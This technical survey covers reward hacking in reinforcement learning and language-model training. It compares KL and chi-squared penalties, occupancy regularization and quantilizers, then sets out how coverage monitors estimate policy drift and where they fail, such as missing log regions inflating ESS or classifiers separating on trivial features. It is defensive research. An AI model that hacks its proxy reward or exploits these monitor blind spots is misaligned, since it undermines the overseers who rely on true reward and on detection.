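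The policy that made every car wait briefly is a case of sideways movement. Its proxy had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true reward, so the required fraction is only 0.32. But the policy gains 0.35 standard deviations of proxy reward at a divergence of 2.45, a fraction of 0.22. Under Theorem 5.1, it could lose up to 1.77 units of true reward. Under the bound from Liu and colleagues, it could lose up to 1.74, which is exactly what it loses. The high correlation didn't protect against this hack, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would.

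### Why similar actions are not enough

The two policies' action probabilities in each state are easy to calculate and compare, but small differences in actions can add up, as the diabetes simulator in the first section showed. Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments confirm that this is a problem in training. They tried penalties of many strengths on differences in action probabilities, and none brought the median true reward in that simulator above the reference policy's.

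Their four-state example shows that no penalty of this kind can give a general guarantee, whichever of the usual divergences it uses and however it is scaled. In the example, the candidate is twice as likely as the reference policy to leave a state with high true reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, the reference policy leaves with a probability of 1 per cent at each step and the candidate with 2 per cent. This small difference reduces the discounted time the candidate spends in the good state by about a third.

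The problem gets worse as the horizon lengthens. At a discount factor of 0.999, the two probabilities are even closer, at 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, but the candidate again spends about a third less time in the good state. As the discount factor approaches 1, the difference in action probabilities approaches zero, while the loss of true reward approaches $(1-r)/6$ standard deviations. However strong the penalty is, hacking becomes worthwhile at a long enough horizon. An occupancy divergence does not shrink in this way because it includes the time spent in each state.

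For a language model that answers a single prompt, the two approaches are equivalent. The policy doesn't influence which prompt arrives, so policies can differ only in their responses. The equivalence also holds for the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence if each word fragment counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of fragments leads to each partial text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the equivalence to fail for models that hold long conversations or use tools, where the user or the software also affects what happens next.

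### Chi-squared and KL divergence

KL divergence is the standard penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements. It differs from chi-squared in how it treats large density ratios:

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\log L]\qquad\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[L-1]$$

KL and chi-squared divergence both average a penalty over the candidate's behaviour. The penalty depends on the ratio of a behaviour's probability under the candidate to its probability in the reference data. KL uses the logarithm of this ratio, so making a behaviour ten times rarer in the reference data always adds the same amount to its penalty. Chi-squared uses the ratio itself, so the penalty becomes ten times as large.

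The example of the stopped cars shows how much the two divergences can differ. When the reference policy leaves 1 per cent of cars stopped and the candidate leaves 30 per cent, the KL divergence is 0.81 and the chi-squared divergence is 8.5. If the reference policy instead stops only one car in 10,000 and the rest merge at once, the KL divergence rises to 2.2 and the chi-squared divergence to about 900. The candidate behaves the same way in both cases, but in the second there is a hundred times less evidence about what stopping leads to.

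Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this steep penalty is why chi-squared works better against reward hacking. In their language-model example, a model trained with a KL penalty could still produce nonsensical text, while a chi-squared penalty kept the text closer to the reference model's. Chi-squared is also preferable mathematically because the basic bound needs only a finite standard deviation, and no equivalent bound holds for KL divergence when rewards occasionally take extreme values.

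### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and study how often the error is very large. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Their main theorem shows that if proxy returns are heavy-tailed under the reference policy and have a finite average, then for any target return and any positive KL bound, some policy has an average proxy return above the target and a KL divergence from the reference below the bound.

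The construction raises the probability of extremely high-scoring outputs by a small amount. For example, suppose the probability that an output scores above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for $x \ge 1$. The table compares two ways of raising the average score by about 15.

| Scores that become more frequent | Reference probability | Candidate probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
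| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The candidate in the second row achieves the same gain with rarer and more extreme outputs, and its KL divergence is about 500 times smaller. If the probability fell exponentially instead, as $e^{-x}$, both candidates would have a KL divergence of about 10, so more extreme outputs would not reduce it.

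By contrast, the basic bound implies that a policy must have a chi-squared divergence of at least about 300 to raise the average score by 15, because the scores in this illustration have a standard deviation of 0.87. Kwa and colleagues describe their result as a weakness of KL divergence that remains when the penalty applies to occupancy measures. This weakness does not extend to chi-squared divergence when the variance is finite. If the tails are heavy enough to make the variance infinite, the chi-squared bound sets no limit either.

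The policies in the theorem are not necessarily harmful. If the true reward has light tails, its average approaches the reference policy's as the KL divergence goes to zero, so the enormous gain in proxy reward adds almost nothing to the true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Applying their theorem to the negative of the true reward gives a more serious result. If real losses are heavy-tailed, as they may be where rare disasters are possible, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference can be arbitrarily bad.

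Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random word fragments with both models, and 16,000 responses from a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal for the smaller model on random text and the larger model on chat responses, but were ambiguous for the larger model on random text. They also searched directly for high-scoring text, but a policy that produced the best text found one time in a hundred would gain less than 0.03 in reward at a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it doesn't rule out rarer, higher scores.

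The theorem shows that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence would both grow. The problem also cannot arise if the proxy reward is bounded, as it is for a verifier that gives only 0 or 1. However, bounding the reward is less attractive when real outcomes have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program, which would no longer take account of huge gains and losses if its reward were capped.

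Kwa and colleagues also show that the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and that the true reward has no upper limit. Independence is the doubtful assumption. In earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues, optimising against small reward models eventually lowered the true score. Kwa and colleagues suspect that outputs with large errors also tend to have features people dislike, which would make the errors dependent on the true reward.

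### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers (2016) limit the density ratio directly. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. Every density ratio is then at most $1/q$, so the probability of any harm and the expected amount of harm are at most $1/q$ times what they are under the reference policy. With $q$ at one tenth, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs of the reference policy occurs at most once in 100 runs of the quantilizer.

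This guarantee holds even if the proxy and true rewards are uncorrelated. However, it doesn't ensure improvement, and it limits harm only loosely when $q$ is small. For example, if 1 per cent of the reference policy's cars stay stopped on the ramp, and those runs have the highest average speed, a quantilizer with $q$ at 1 per cent would stop every car.

Theorem 5.1 adds a lower bound on the true gain when proxy and true rewards are correlated. A quantilizer that chooses from the top fraction $q$ has a chi-squared divergence of $1/q-1$, which is 1 for the top half and 9 for the top tenth, as in the worked example. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, the average proxy gain is 0.80 standard deviations for the top half and 1.75 for the top tenth. At a correlation of 0.8, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least about 0.25 for the top half. For the top tenth the bound is about −0.06,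 so the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement.

### Testing the penalty in training

Theorem 5.1 suggests training on the proxy reward minus a penalty, $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Laidlaw and colleagues call this method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* tested an early version in a simple gridworld and a vehicle-control environment, and the later study extended the tests to five settings.

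ORPO has to estimate the density ratio because calculating the occupancy measure exactly is infeasible in a complex simulator. In each round, it collects runs from the candidate and the reference policy, then trains a second neural network, the discriminator, to tell which policy each state-action pair came from. A perfectly trained discriminator would output the logarithm of the density ratio. ORPO uses the discriminator's output to reduce the reward of pairs that are more typical of the candidate than of the reference, then updates the candidate with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

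Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on occupancy and on action probabilities, using both chi-squared and KL divergence. They trained five policies with different random seeds for every strength of each penalty. The table gives the median true reward at the best strength. Higher is better.

| Setting | Reference | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
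| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,290 | −1,250 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −73,400 | −74,800 | −48,900 | −47,600 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action | same as action |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

All of these policies avoided the collapse seen in training on the proxy alone. The occupancy penalties did better than the action penalties in every environment where the two differ. In the traffic and glucose simulators, the chi-squared occupancy penalty achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator it achieved only 11 per cent, so avoiding a hack there meant giving up most of the possible improvement. In the gridworld, the policy trained with this penalty did better than the one trained on the true reward, so the latter evidently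 wasn't optimal.

The advantage of chi-squared over KL is less consistent. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested penalties on states alone, and a KL penalty of this type gave the best pandemic result overall, −10.24. In the traffic simulator, the state-only chi-squared penalty scored −2,180, worse than either action penalty. For the language model, a separate model acting as judge preferred the chi-squared policy to the reference in a median of 52.8 per cent of comparisons, against 51.5 per cent for KL. The clearer difference was in reliability, because one of the five KL runs hacked the proxy and won only 12 per cent of its comparisons.

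All the scores in the table overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a designer relying on a proxy wouldn't have. Outside the language-model setting, they tested seven strengths of the chi-squared penalty in each of four environments. The median policy had a higher true reward than the reference in 17 of these 28 cases with the occupancy penalty and in 7 with the action penalty. The occupancy penalty's advantage therefore doesn't depend on picking the best strength, but a designer choosing blindly from the same range could easily have ended up with a worse policy than the reference.

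One failure seems to conflict with the theorem. In the glucose simulator, the strongest chi-squared occupancy penalty corresponds to assuming no correlation, the most cautious choice the formula allows. An exact optimum under that penalty could not have a lower true return than the reference policy, yet the median trained policy scored −113,300 and the reference policy scored −72,600. The training algorithm or the discriminator was probably too inexact for the guarantee to apply. ORPO also caps the discriminator's penalty to keep training stable, which weakens the penalty for the pairs with the largest density ratios. Raising or lowering the cap by a factor of ten made little difference in the four settings, but each test used the best penalty strength.

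### Planning for the worst true reward

Liu and colleagues argue that ORPO's guarantee is weak against the least favourable true reward. They instead train the candidate against an adversary that chooses the least favourable reward with a given correlation to the proxy. The adversary's best choice has an exact formula, which assigns low rewards to pairs with a high density ratio, as far as the correlation allows. Substituting this formula into the problem gives the geometric bound above, which becomes the training objective.

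They also found that ORPO's discriminator received too few updates in each round to estimate the ratios well, so ORPO policies still visited some pairs that the reference policy never did. A version with more discriminator training visited such pairs much less often and had a better worst-case reward. This suggests that at least part of the gap between the theorem and the experiments comes from poor estimates of coverage.

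In the same five settings, the worst-case method had a higher worst-case reward than ORPO and remained competitive on the true reward. The higher worst-case reward is expected, because the method trains on that quantity. In a broader and more informative test, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulators. The worst-case method's policies generally had higher and less variable average scores than ORPO's.

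A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles. The adversary can then change only the weights, which rules out bizarre rewards and lets designers see which features leave a policy most exposed. But this version's advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from training. Such omissions are common in practice. The pandemic proxy, for example, failed because it left out political cost.

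The method still requires a value for the correlation. Liu and colleagues tried several and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case reward. This avoids using the true reward but doesn't show what the actual correlation is. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 in the traffic simulator to 0.9 in the glucose simulator. If the actual correlation is lower than the chosen value, the true reward may be worse than the worst case the policy was trained for.

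Estimating coverage is also a problem. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator found no pairs outside the reference policy's behaviour for any of the trained policies, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have failed to recognise them. If a discriminator misses rare behaviour, it assigns that behaviour a low density ratio, and the penalty disappears where the theorem most depends on it.

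## How does a monitor measure coverage?

The guarantees for policies that stay near the reference depend on the true density ratio, which a monitor can only estimate from samples of behaviour. It can reweight the old logs, score the candidate's actions with the logging policy, train a classifier to tell the two policies apart, or measure distances between summaries of their behaviour. These methods need different kinds of access and have different blind spots.

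### Reweighting the logs

The cheapest method doesn't run the candidate at all. It takes episodes recorded from the logging policy and computes how probable each recorded action is under both policies, at a cost of one pass through each model per action. The weight of an episode with $T$ steps is

$$w=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi_{\text{cand}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The candidate must stay inside the logging policy's support, which *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) lists as a standard assumption. When the policies differ a lot, a handful of episodes carry most of the total weight. The effective sample size (ESS) measures this imbalance across $n$ logged episodes:

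$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It is 1 when all the weights are equal and $1/n$ when a single episode has all the weight. If $k$ episodes share the weight equally and the rest have none, it is $k/n$.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) justifies the formula with an argument from the statistician Art Owen. Suppose every episode's reward has the same variance $\sigma^2$ and the weights are fixed. The weighted average then has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$, while a plain average of $m$ rewards has variance $\sigma^2/m$. The two are equal when $m=(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, so the weighted log gives as precise an average as $m$ unweighted episodes. Dividing $m$ by $n$ expresses it as a share of the logged episodes.

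The link to chi-squared divergence takes one more step. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $n^2$ gives the squared mean of the weights over the mean of their squares. In a large log, the mean approaches 1. The mean square approaches 1 plus the variance of the weights, and that variance is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole episodes. Therefore

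$$\text{ESS}\approx\frac{1}{1+\chi^2}$$

*Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) defines effective sample size as this expression multiplied by the number of samples. In the first on-ramp example, where the divergence is about 8.5, the expression is about 0.105, so 1,000 logged episodes have an effective sample size of about 105.

Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, prove a bound that relates this number to the error of the weighted estimate. For any quantity between −1 and 1, the estimate has a mean squared error of at most $4(1+\chi^2)/n$, so the typical error with the 1,000 episodes from the ramp is at most about 0.2. They also note that $1+\chi^2$ is at least $e^{D_{\text{KL}}}$, so a language model with a KL divergence of 10 from its reference would need at least 22,000 logged responses for each effective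 one.

### What long episodes do to the weights

The weights multiply across steps, and so does $1+\chi^2$ if the steps are independent. Agapiou and colleagues derive this for any target and reference distributions that consist of identical independent parts. The results below assume a divergence of 0.5 at every step.

| Steps | True ESS | Logged episodes per effective episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
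| 6 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 3,300 |
| 50 | about $10^{-9}$ | 640 million |

No real log could produce the last figure. With 2,000 episodes, the formula's minimum is 0.0005, so candidates with true values of 0.0003 and $10^{-9}$ would both come out near it. ESS cannot rank candidates at this level. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which tracks ESS over batches of 2,048 language-model responses, notes the same kind of limit at 1/2,048.

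A fixed ESS threshold also becomes stricter as tasks get longer. The Wordle study set its threshold at 0.05, and a game has at most six guesses. At that threshold, a candidate with the same divergence at every step would pass with a per-step divergence of up to 0.65 over six steps, but only up to 0.06 over fifty.

It is pessimistic to assume that steps are independent and that each differs equally from the reference. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the collapse depends on all the parts playing a similar role. A candidate that departs from the reference at one of an episode's fifty decisions, and copies it at the rest, loses no more than it would in a one-step episode.

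Text is close to the harsh case because a language model makes a separate choice for every word fragment. If each of 500 fragments contributed a divergence of only 0.01, the ESS for the whole response would be about 0.007. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization* therefore also reports a measure that averages over fragments instead of multiplying. For each recorded fragment, it computes $e^{\lambda}-\lambda-1$, where $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the candidate's probability divided by the logging policy's, and then takes the mean. Each term is zero where the policies agree and positive where they differ. Over many fragments, the average approaches the KL divergence of the logging policy from the candidate. Averaging makes long and short responses comparable, but small differences per fragment can still add up to a large difference over the full response.

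*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) also avoids the multiplication. It weights state-action pairs by the ratio of the two occupancy measures, which must be estimated separately because action probabilities alone don't determine it.

### When ESS looks healthy and should not

ESS uses only the weights in the log, so behaviour missing from the log cannot lower it. Suppose 5 per cent of the candidate's behaviour falls in a region that the reference policy enters with probability one in a million, and the rest matches the reference exactly. The true ESS is about 0.0004. But a log of 2,000 episodes has a 99.8 per cent chance of containing none from that region. Every weight is then 0.95, and equal weights give a measured ESS of 1. About one log in 500 does contain such an episode, and its weight of 50,000 lowers the measured ESS to about 0.0005.

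The ramp shows a milder form of the same problem. More than a third of logs with 100 episodes contain no stopped car, and in those the ESS is about 0.92 instead of 0.105. The problem can also occur with random exploration. In the Wordle study, two words in a row at the minimum probability of about 0.001 are enough to reduce a game's probability to about one in a million.

The mean weight is a partial check on coverage. It should be close to 1, and *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) lists it as a diagnostic alongside ESS. In the example it is 0.95, and the shortfall of 0.05 is exactly the share of the candidate's behaviour that the log lacks. With real weights, sampling noise can hide a shortfall of this size. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1, their mean over 2,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.02, so the shortfall is just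 noticeable. If the standard deviation is 3, the standard error is about 0.07, and the shortfall can't be distinguished from noise.

A policy in the Wordle study shows a much larger shortfall. Its ESS rounded to 0.00, which means fewer than 10 effective episodes out of 2,000, yet its largest weight was only 15.3. Together, these figures imply a mean weight below 0.08, so the log probably lacked more than nine-tenths of the policy's behaviour. Dividing by the total weight when estimating the proxy score concealed this shortfall, because the estimate came to 0.504, close to the actual 0.563. Without that division, the estimate was 0.113.

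A mean weight far above 1 suggests a different fault, an error in the probabilities used for the recorded actions. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of treatment policies for stroke patients, the ESS was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21 per cent, against a commonly recommended minimum of 10 per cent. The largest weight was $9.8\times10^{14}$. If the weights were exact, they would average 1, and the chance of one that large would be less than one in 900 trillion per patient. It is more likely that the probabilities used for the recorded treatments were badly wrong for some patients.

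*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found that estimating the logging policy from the same log often gave more accurate results than using its true probabilities. In the ramp example, a log of 100 episodes might happen to contain two stopped cars instead of one. Using the true probability of 0.01 makes each car count 30 times, so together they count twice as much as they should. Using the observed frequency of 0.02 makes each count 15 times, which gives exactly the right estimate. If the log contains no stopped cars, neither method has anything to reweight.

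### The dispute over ESS as a measure of reliability

Several statisticians object to the common practice of treating a high ESS as evidence that an estimate of reward is reliable. According to Elvira and colleagues, the formula was meant to approximate the number of episodes from the candidate itself that would give an equally accurate estimate. Its derivation uses two rough expansions and drops the reward, so the same weights can give a good estimate of one quantity and a terrible estimate of another. For instance, ESS is 1 when the candidate is identical to the reference, but an estimate of how often a very rare event happens can still be nearly worthless.

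In the simulations with two bell curves of equal width, the formula overstated the true value at every distance between the centres, and the error grew with the distance. When the reference was the wider curve, the formula sometimes understated the true value, so a low ESS doesn't prove that an estimate is bad either.

In *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, a critique for ICML 2026, Dutta, Liu and Tang add that effective sample size has no clear meaning for the many methods that estimate a policy's reward from logs without reweighting. They recommend reporting the width of a confidence interval. In simulations, where the true reward is known, they also recommend checking how often such intervals contain it. They call this "empirical coverage", which is unrelated to coverage of behaviour.

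These objections matter most to someone who wants to know a candidate's reward. A coverage monitor uses ESS to measure how far the candidate has moved, and ESS does this within the limits of the log. Confidence intervals wouldn't solve the problem of the missing region, because an interval calculated from a log with no data from that region can be narrow and still exclude the true value.

### Scoring the candidate's own actions

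A monitor can measure coverage by starting from actions that the candidate policy chose and computing how probable each one was under the logging policy. This requires the logging policy's probabilities but not the candidate's. The actions can come from the candidate's own runs. If running it is too risky, the candidate can choose an action in each logged situation without executing it, but this leaves out any states outside the log that the candidate would have reached.

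*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* uses a simple measure of coverage, the floor fraction, which is the share of the candidate's guesses that the logging policy gives roughly its minimum exploration probability. The cut-off is approximate because players cannot repeat a word, so the minimum rises slightly with each guess.

Sampling from the candidate makes it easy to find regions that the reference rarely visits. If 5 per cent of the candidate's actions fall in such regions, a sample of 100 actions will include at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time. The 2,000 logged episodes in the earlier example almost never included one.

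The floor fraction doesn't accumulate over an episode, so it can be zero when ESS is very low. For example, if a logging policy splits its guesses evenly between two words at every turn and a candidate always plays the first one, the ESS after six turns is 1/64, or about 0.016, although the candidate has never played an unusual word.

The floor fraction also ignores how the unusual actions are distributed. Suppose the logging policy favours six words and gives the other 150 only the minimum probability. One candidate spreads 15 per cent of its guesses evenly over those 150 words. It is almost identical to the logging policy, which plays them about 14 per cent of the time because of its exploration. Another candidate puts the whole 15 per cent on one of these words, so it plays that word 156 times as often as the logging policy does, and the chi-squared divergence for one guess is about 23.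 Both candidates have a floor fraction of 0.15. A sensible monitor would therefore compare a candidate's floor fraction with the logging policy's own and report a divergence next to it.

Language models give every word fragment some probability, but nobody designs the minimum, so a monitor for text would have to choose a cut-off or use the average log-probability of the candidate's responses under the reference. Subtracting that average from the responses' average log-probability under the candidate gives the KL divergence. An average over a long response can hide a few very improbable fragments, which counting the fragments below a cut-off would catch.

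### Training a classifier to tell the policies apart

A classifier needs no action probabilities, only samples of both policies' behaviour. The monitor collects equal numbers of state-action pairs from each policy and trains a model to output $D$, the probability that a given pair came from the candidate. By Bayes' rule, the best possible classifier outputs $\mu_{\text{cand}}/(\mu_{\text{cand}}+\mu_{\text{ref}})$, so

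$$L(s,a)=\frac{D(s,a)}{1-D(s,a)}$$

On average, 30 of every 31 stopped cars in the pooled ramp data come from the candidate, so the classifier should output 30/31 for a stopped car, which gives the correct ratio, $L = 30$. Like ORPO's discriminator, the classifier is trained on whole runs, so the ratio includes long-run effects. Averaging $L-1$ over the candidate's samples estimates the chi-squared divergence. The classifier's accuracy is a poor substitute for this estimate. On the ramp, even the best possible classifier is right only 65 per cent of the time, because most cars merge under both policies.

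The method becomes unreliable when the two policies are very different. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that ratios from classifiers are typically good when the KL divergence is below about 20 and often severely wrong above that. At 20, the candidate's typical samples are hundreds of millions of times as probable under the candidate as under the reference, so two samples of ordinary size hardly overlap. More data helps very little. In the paper's toy problem, error fell only linearly as sample size grew exponentially. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that when the two training sets are too easy to separate, as photographs and pure noise are, the classifier reaches very high accuracy without learning much about either, and its weights practically stop changing. Long texts can easily run into this problem, because a response of 1,000 word fragments reaches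 a divergence of 20 with an average of only 0.02 per fragment.

The telescoping method builds a chain of intermediate datasets between the two original ones, trains a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiplies the resulting ratios. A monitor could use checkpoints saved during training as a source of intermediate behaviour. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that each classifier is trained on its own pair of datasets but then applied to points from the original two, which may not have appeared in its training data. It proposes training one classifier on all the datasets together. *Classification Diffusion Models* states that the telescoping method fails on image datasets more complicated than handwritten digits.

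An alarm doesn't always need an accurate ratio. In the missing-region example, 2,000 samples from each policy would include about 100 of the candidate's visits to the region and almost certainly none of the reference's. That is enough to conclude, at 95 per cent confidence, that the ratio there is at least 33. The true ratio is 50,000, but a lower bound of 33 might be enough to raise an alarm. It is harder to deal with a classifier that may separate the policies by something trivial. If the candidate began every answer with the same greeting, the classifier could reach near-perfect accuracy from the greeting without learning anything about the rest of the answer.

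### Distances between internal representations

For free text, a monitor can turn each response into a vector (a list of numbers taken from inside a neural network) and measure how far the candidate's vectors are from the reference's. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) takes the vectors from a reward model trained to keep information that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. The reference is the language model after it has been trained to imitate human-written answers but before reinforcement learning.

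An earlier version of the work, *InfoRM* (2024), introduced the Cluster Separation Index. The procedure groups the responses from after reinforcement learning using DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins points in dense neighbourhoods. For each cluster, it multiplies the number of responses by the distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest response from before reinforcement learning. The index is the sum of these products. For example, if one cluster has 900 responses and a distance of 0.1, and another has 100 responses and a distance of 8, the index is 90 + 800 = 890.

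The index grows with the number of responses, so comparisons need samples of equal size. It also measures support more than density, because one odd reference response near a cluster's centre is enough to bring that cluster's distance close to zero. DBSCAN gives all isolated points the same label, and the published pseudocode treats that label as one more cluster. Outliers scattered in every direction would then share a centre that might lie in the middle of the ordinary responses.

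The later version uses Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the reference responses vary in each direction. If they have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the squared distance of a new vector $z$ is

$$d^2=(z-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

A response 5 units from the mean has a squared Mahalanobis distance, $d^2$, of 25 if the reference responses have a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, but only 1 if their standard deviation is 5. When the reference vectors are normally distributed, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution (not to be confused with the chi-squared divergence), which gives each response a p-value. Miao and colleagues flag responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01 and call the share of flagged responses the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. With a threshold of 0.01, this share would be about 1 per cent if training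 had changed nothing.

Some coverage monitors treat flagged responses as hacked, although the calculation shows only that a response is unusual. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) identifies hacks in a separate step. It first sorts responses into clusters by how training on them would change the model, and an expert judge then decides which cluster contains the hacks. The judge's ratings didn't match the ground truth perfectly, but they consistently identified the better cluster. The number of clusters also changed during training, from roughly two at step 10 to three by step 25.

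The choice of network matters at least as much as the choice of distance. A reward model that has learned to ignore a feature will give similar vectors to responses that differ only in that feature. If the candidate exploits that feature, the distance may stay small.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same distance to policies that play Atari video games. They take features from the policy network's last layer before the output, fit a separate mean and covariance for each action, and flag a game screen if its features are too far from every action's fit. If the data already contain anomalies, they fit the mean and covariance to the most tightly grouped subset of points. The method is designed to detect unusual screens rather than changes in the policy. During training, they keep refitting the detector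 to recent data because the policy's features change as it learns. A coverage monitor would have to keep the network and the fit fixed, since refitting would hide the change it is supposed to measure.

### Detectors for whole sequences

Robotics and control have their own detectors, which give each step of a run an anomaly score. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight of them on a simulated moon lander. They fitted each detector to 30 normal runs of a single fixed policy, then tested it on 20 runs for each of nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine control or altered physics. Each fault began at step 166 of a run lasting up to 500 steps.

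In the table, AUROC is the probability that a faulty step scores higher than a normal one from the same point in a run, so 0.5 is chance. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal steps flagged at a threshold that catches 95 per cent of faulty ones. Delay is the average number of steps before the first alarm, up to 334. All figures are averages over the nine faults.

| Detector | What gives a high score | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Delay |
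|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic dynamics model | The next state differs from every sampled prediction | 0.874 | 0.378 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Unusual averages, slopes or correlations in a recent window | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49 |
| Kernel density | Few normal data points nearby | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several prediction models disagree | 0.720 | 0.642 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | A compression network reconstructs the data badly | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130 |
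| Mahalanobis distance | Far from the normal mean | 0.649 | 0.743 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Nearby trajectories separate quickly | 0.539 | 0.742 | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | Small deviations add up over time | 0.495 | 0.806 | 146 |

Mittag and colleagues changed the environment and kept the policy fixed, so their ranking gives little evidence of how these detectors would do on a changed policy. The closest case to a changed policy is probably the stuck engine control, where the lander repeats an action that its policy wouldn't have chosen. The kernel density detector did best in that case, with an AUROC of 0.919, but its false-alarm rate was 51 per cent. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since extended the benchmark to six environments and more than one trained policy.

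Two lessons carry over. The first is that scores should be compared at the same point in a run. The Lyapunov detector's score rises as a run goes on, with or without a fault. Its AUROC was therefore 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps after the fault with steps before it, but only 0.539 when they compared steps from the same point in a run. The same error could affect a coverage monitor, for instance if it compared the first guesses of one Wordle policy with the last guesses of another.

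A good ranking also doesn't guarantee a timely alarm. The dynamics model ranked steps best but had the longest delay, because its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal data. Many faulty steps scored above their normal counterparts but below that threshold.

Some faults are hard for almost any detector to catch because each step looks normal on its own. When the lander's sensors reported old positions, each reading could have come from a normal run, and the best AUROC was 0.697. Nasvytis and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier detectors, which were mostly tested on noise that was independent from one step to the next, whereas a fault such as a smudge on a camera lens produces errors that persist. Their detector, DEXTER, computes many statistics from each sensor's recent history and passes them to isolation forests, which split the data at random and treat a point as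 unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest.

A version of DEXTER also adds up the evidence over time with a cumulative sum:

$$g_t=\max(0,\ g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the score at step $t$, $\nu$ is its normal average and $k$ is an allowance for noise. If the score stays 0.3 above normal and the allowance is 0.1, the total grows by 0.2 per step and reaches 5 after 25 steps, even though no single step stands out. Nasvytis and colleagues found that accumulating the score considerably shortened detection time, but the cumulative sum in OOD-RL-Bench ranked faults no better than chance. The two methods add up different scores, which probably explains the difference, since accumulating a score that carries little information doesn't improve it.

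### What each method needs

The table treats representation distances and sequence detectors separately, because they suit different kinds of data.

| Method | Needs exact probabilities? | Handles open-ended text? | Includes long-run effects? | Works without running the candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights and ESS | Yes, for both policies, though estimates can replace the logging policy's | Yes, but ESS collapses for long responses | Yes, over the whole episode | Yes |
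| Candidate's actions scored by the logging policy, including the floor fraction | Only the logging policy's | Yes, with a chosen cut-off instead of a floor | Only if the situations come from the candidate's own runs | Partly, if it chooses actions in logged situations |
| Classifier | No | Yes, but the ratios become unreliable when the texts are easy to tell apart | Yes, if it learns from full runs | No |
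| Representation distances | No | Yes | Only as far as the vectors capture them | No |
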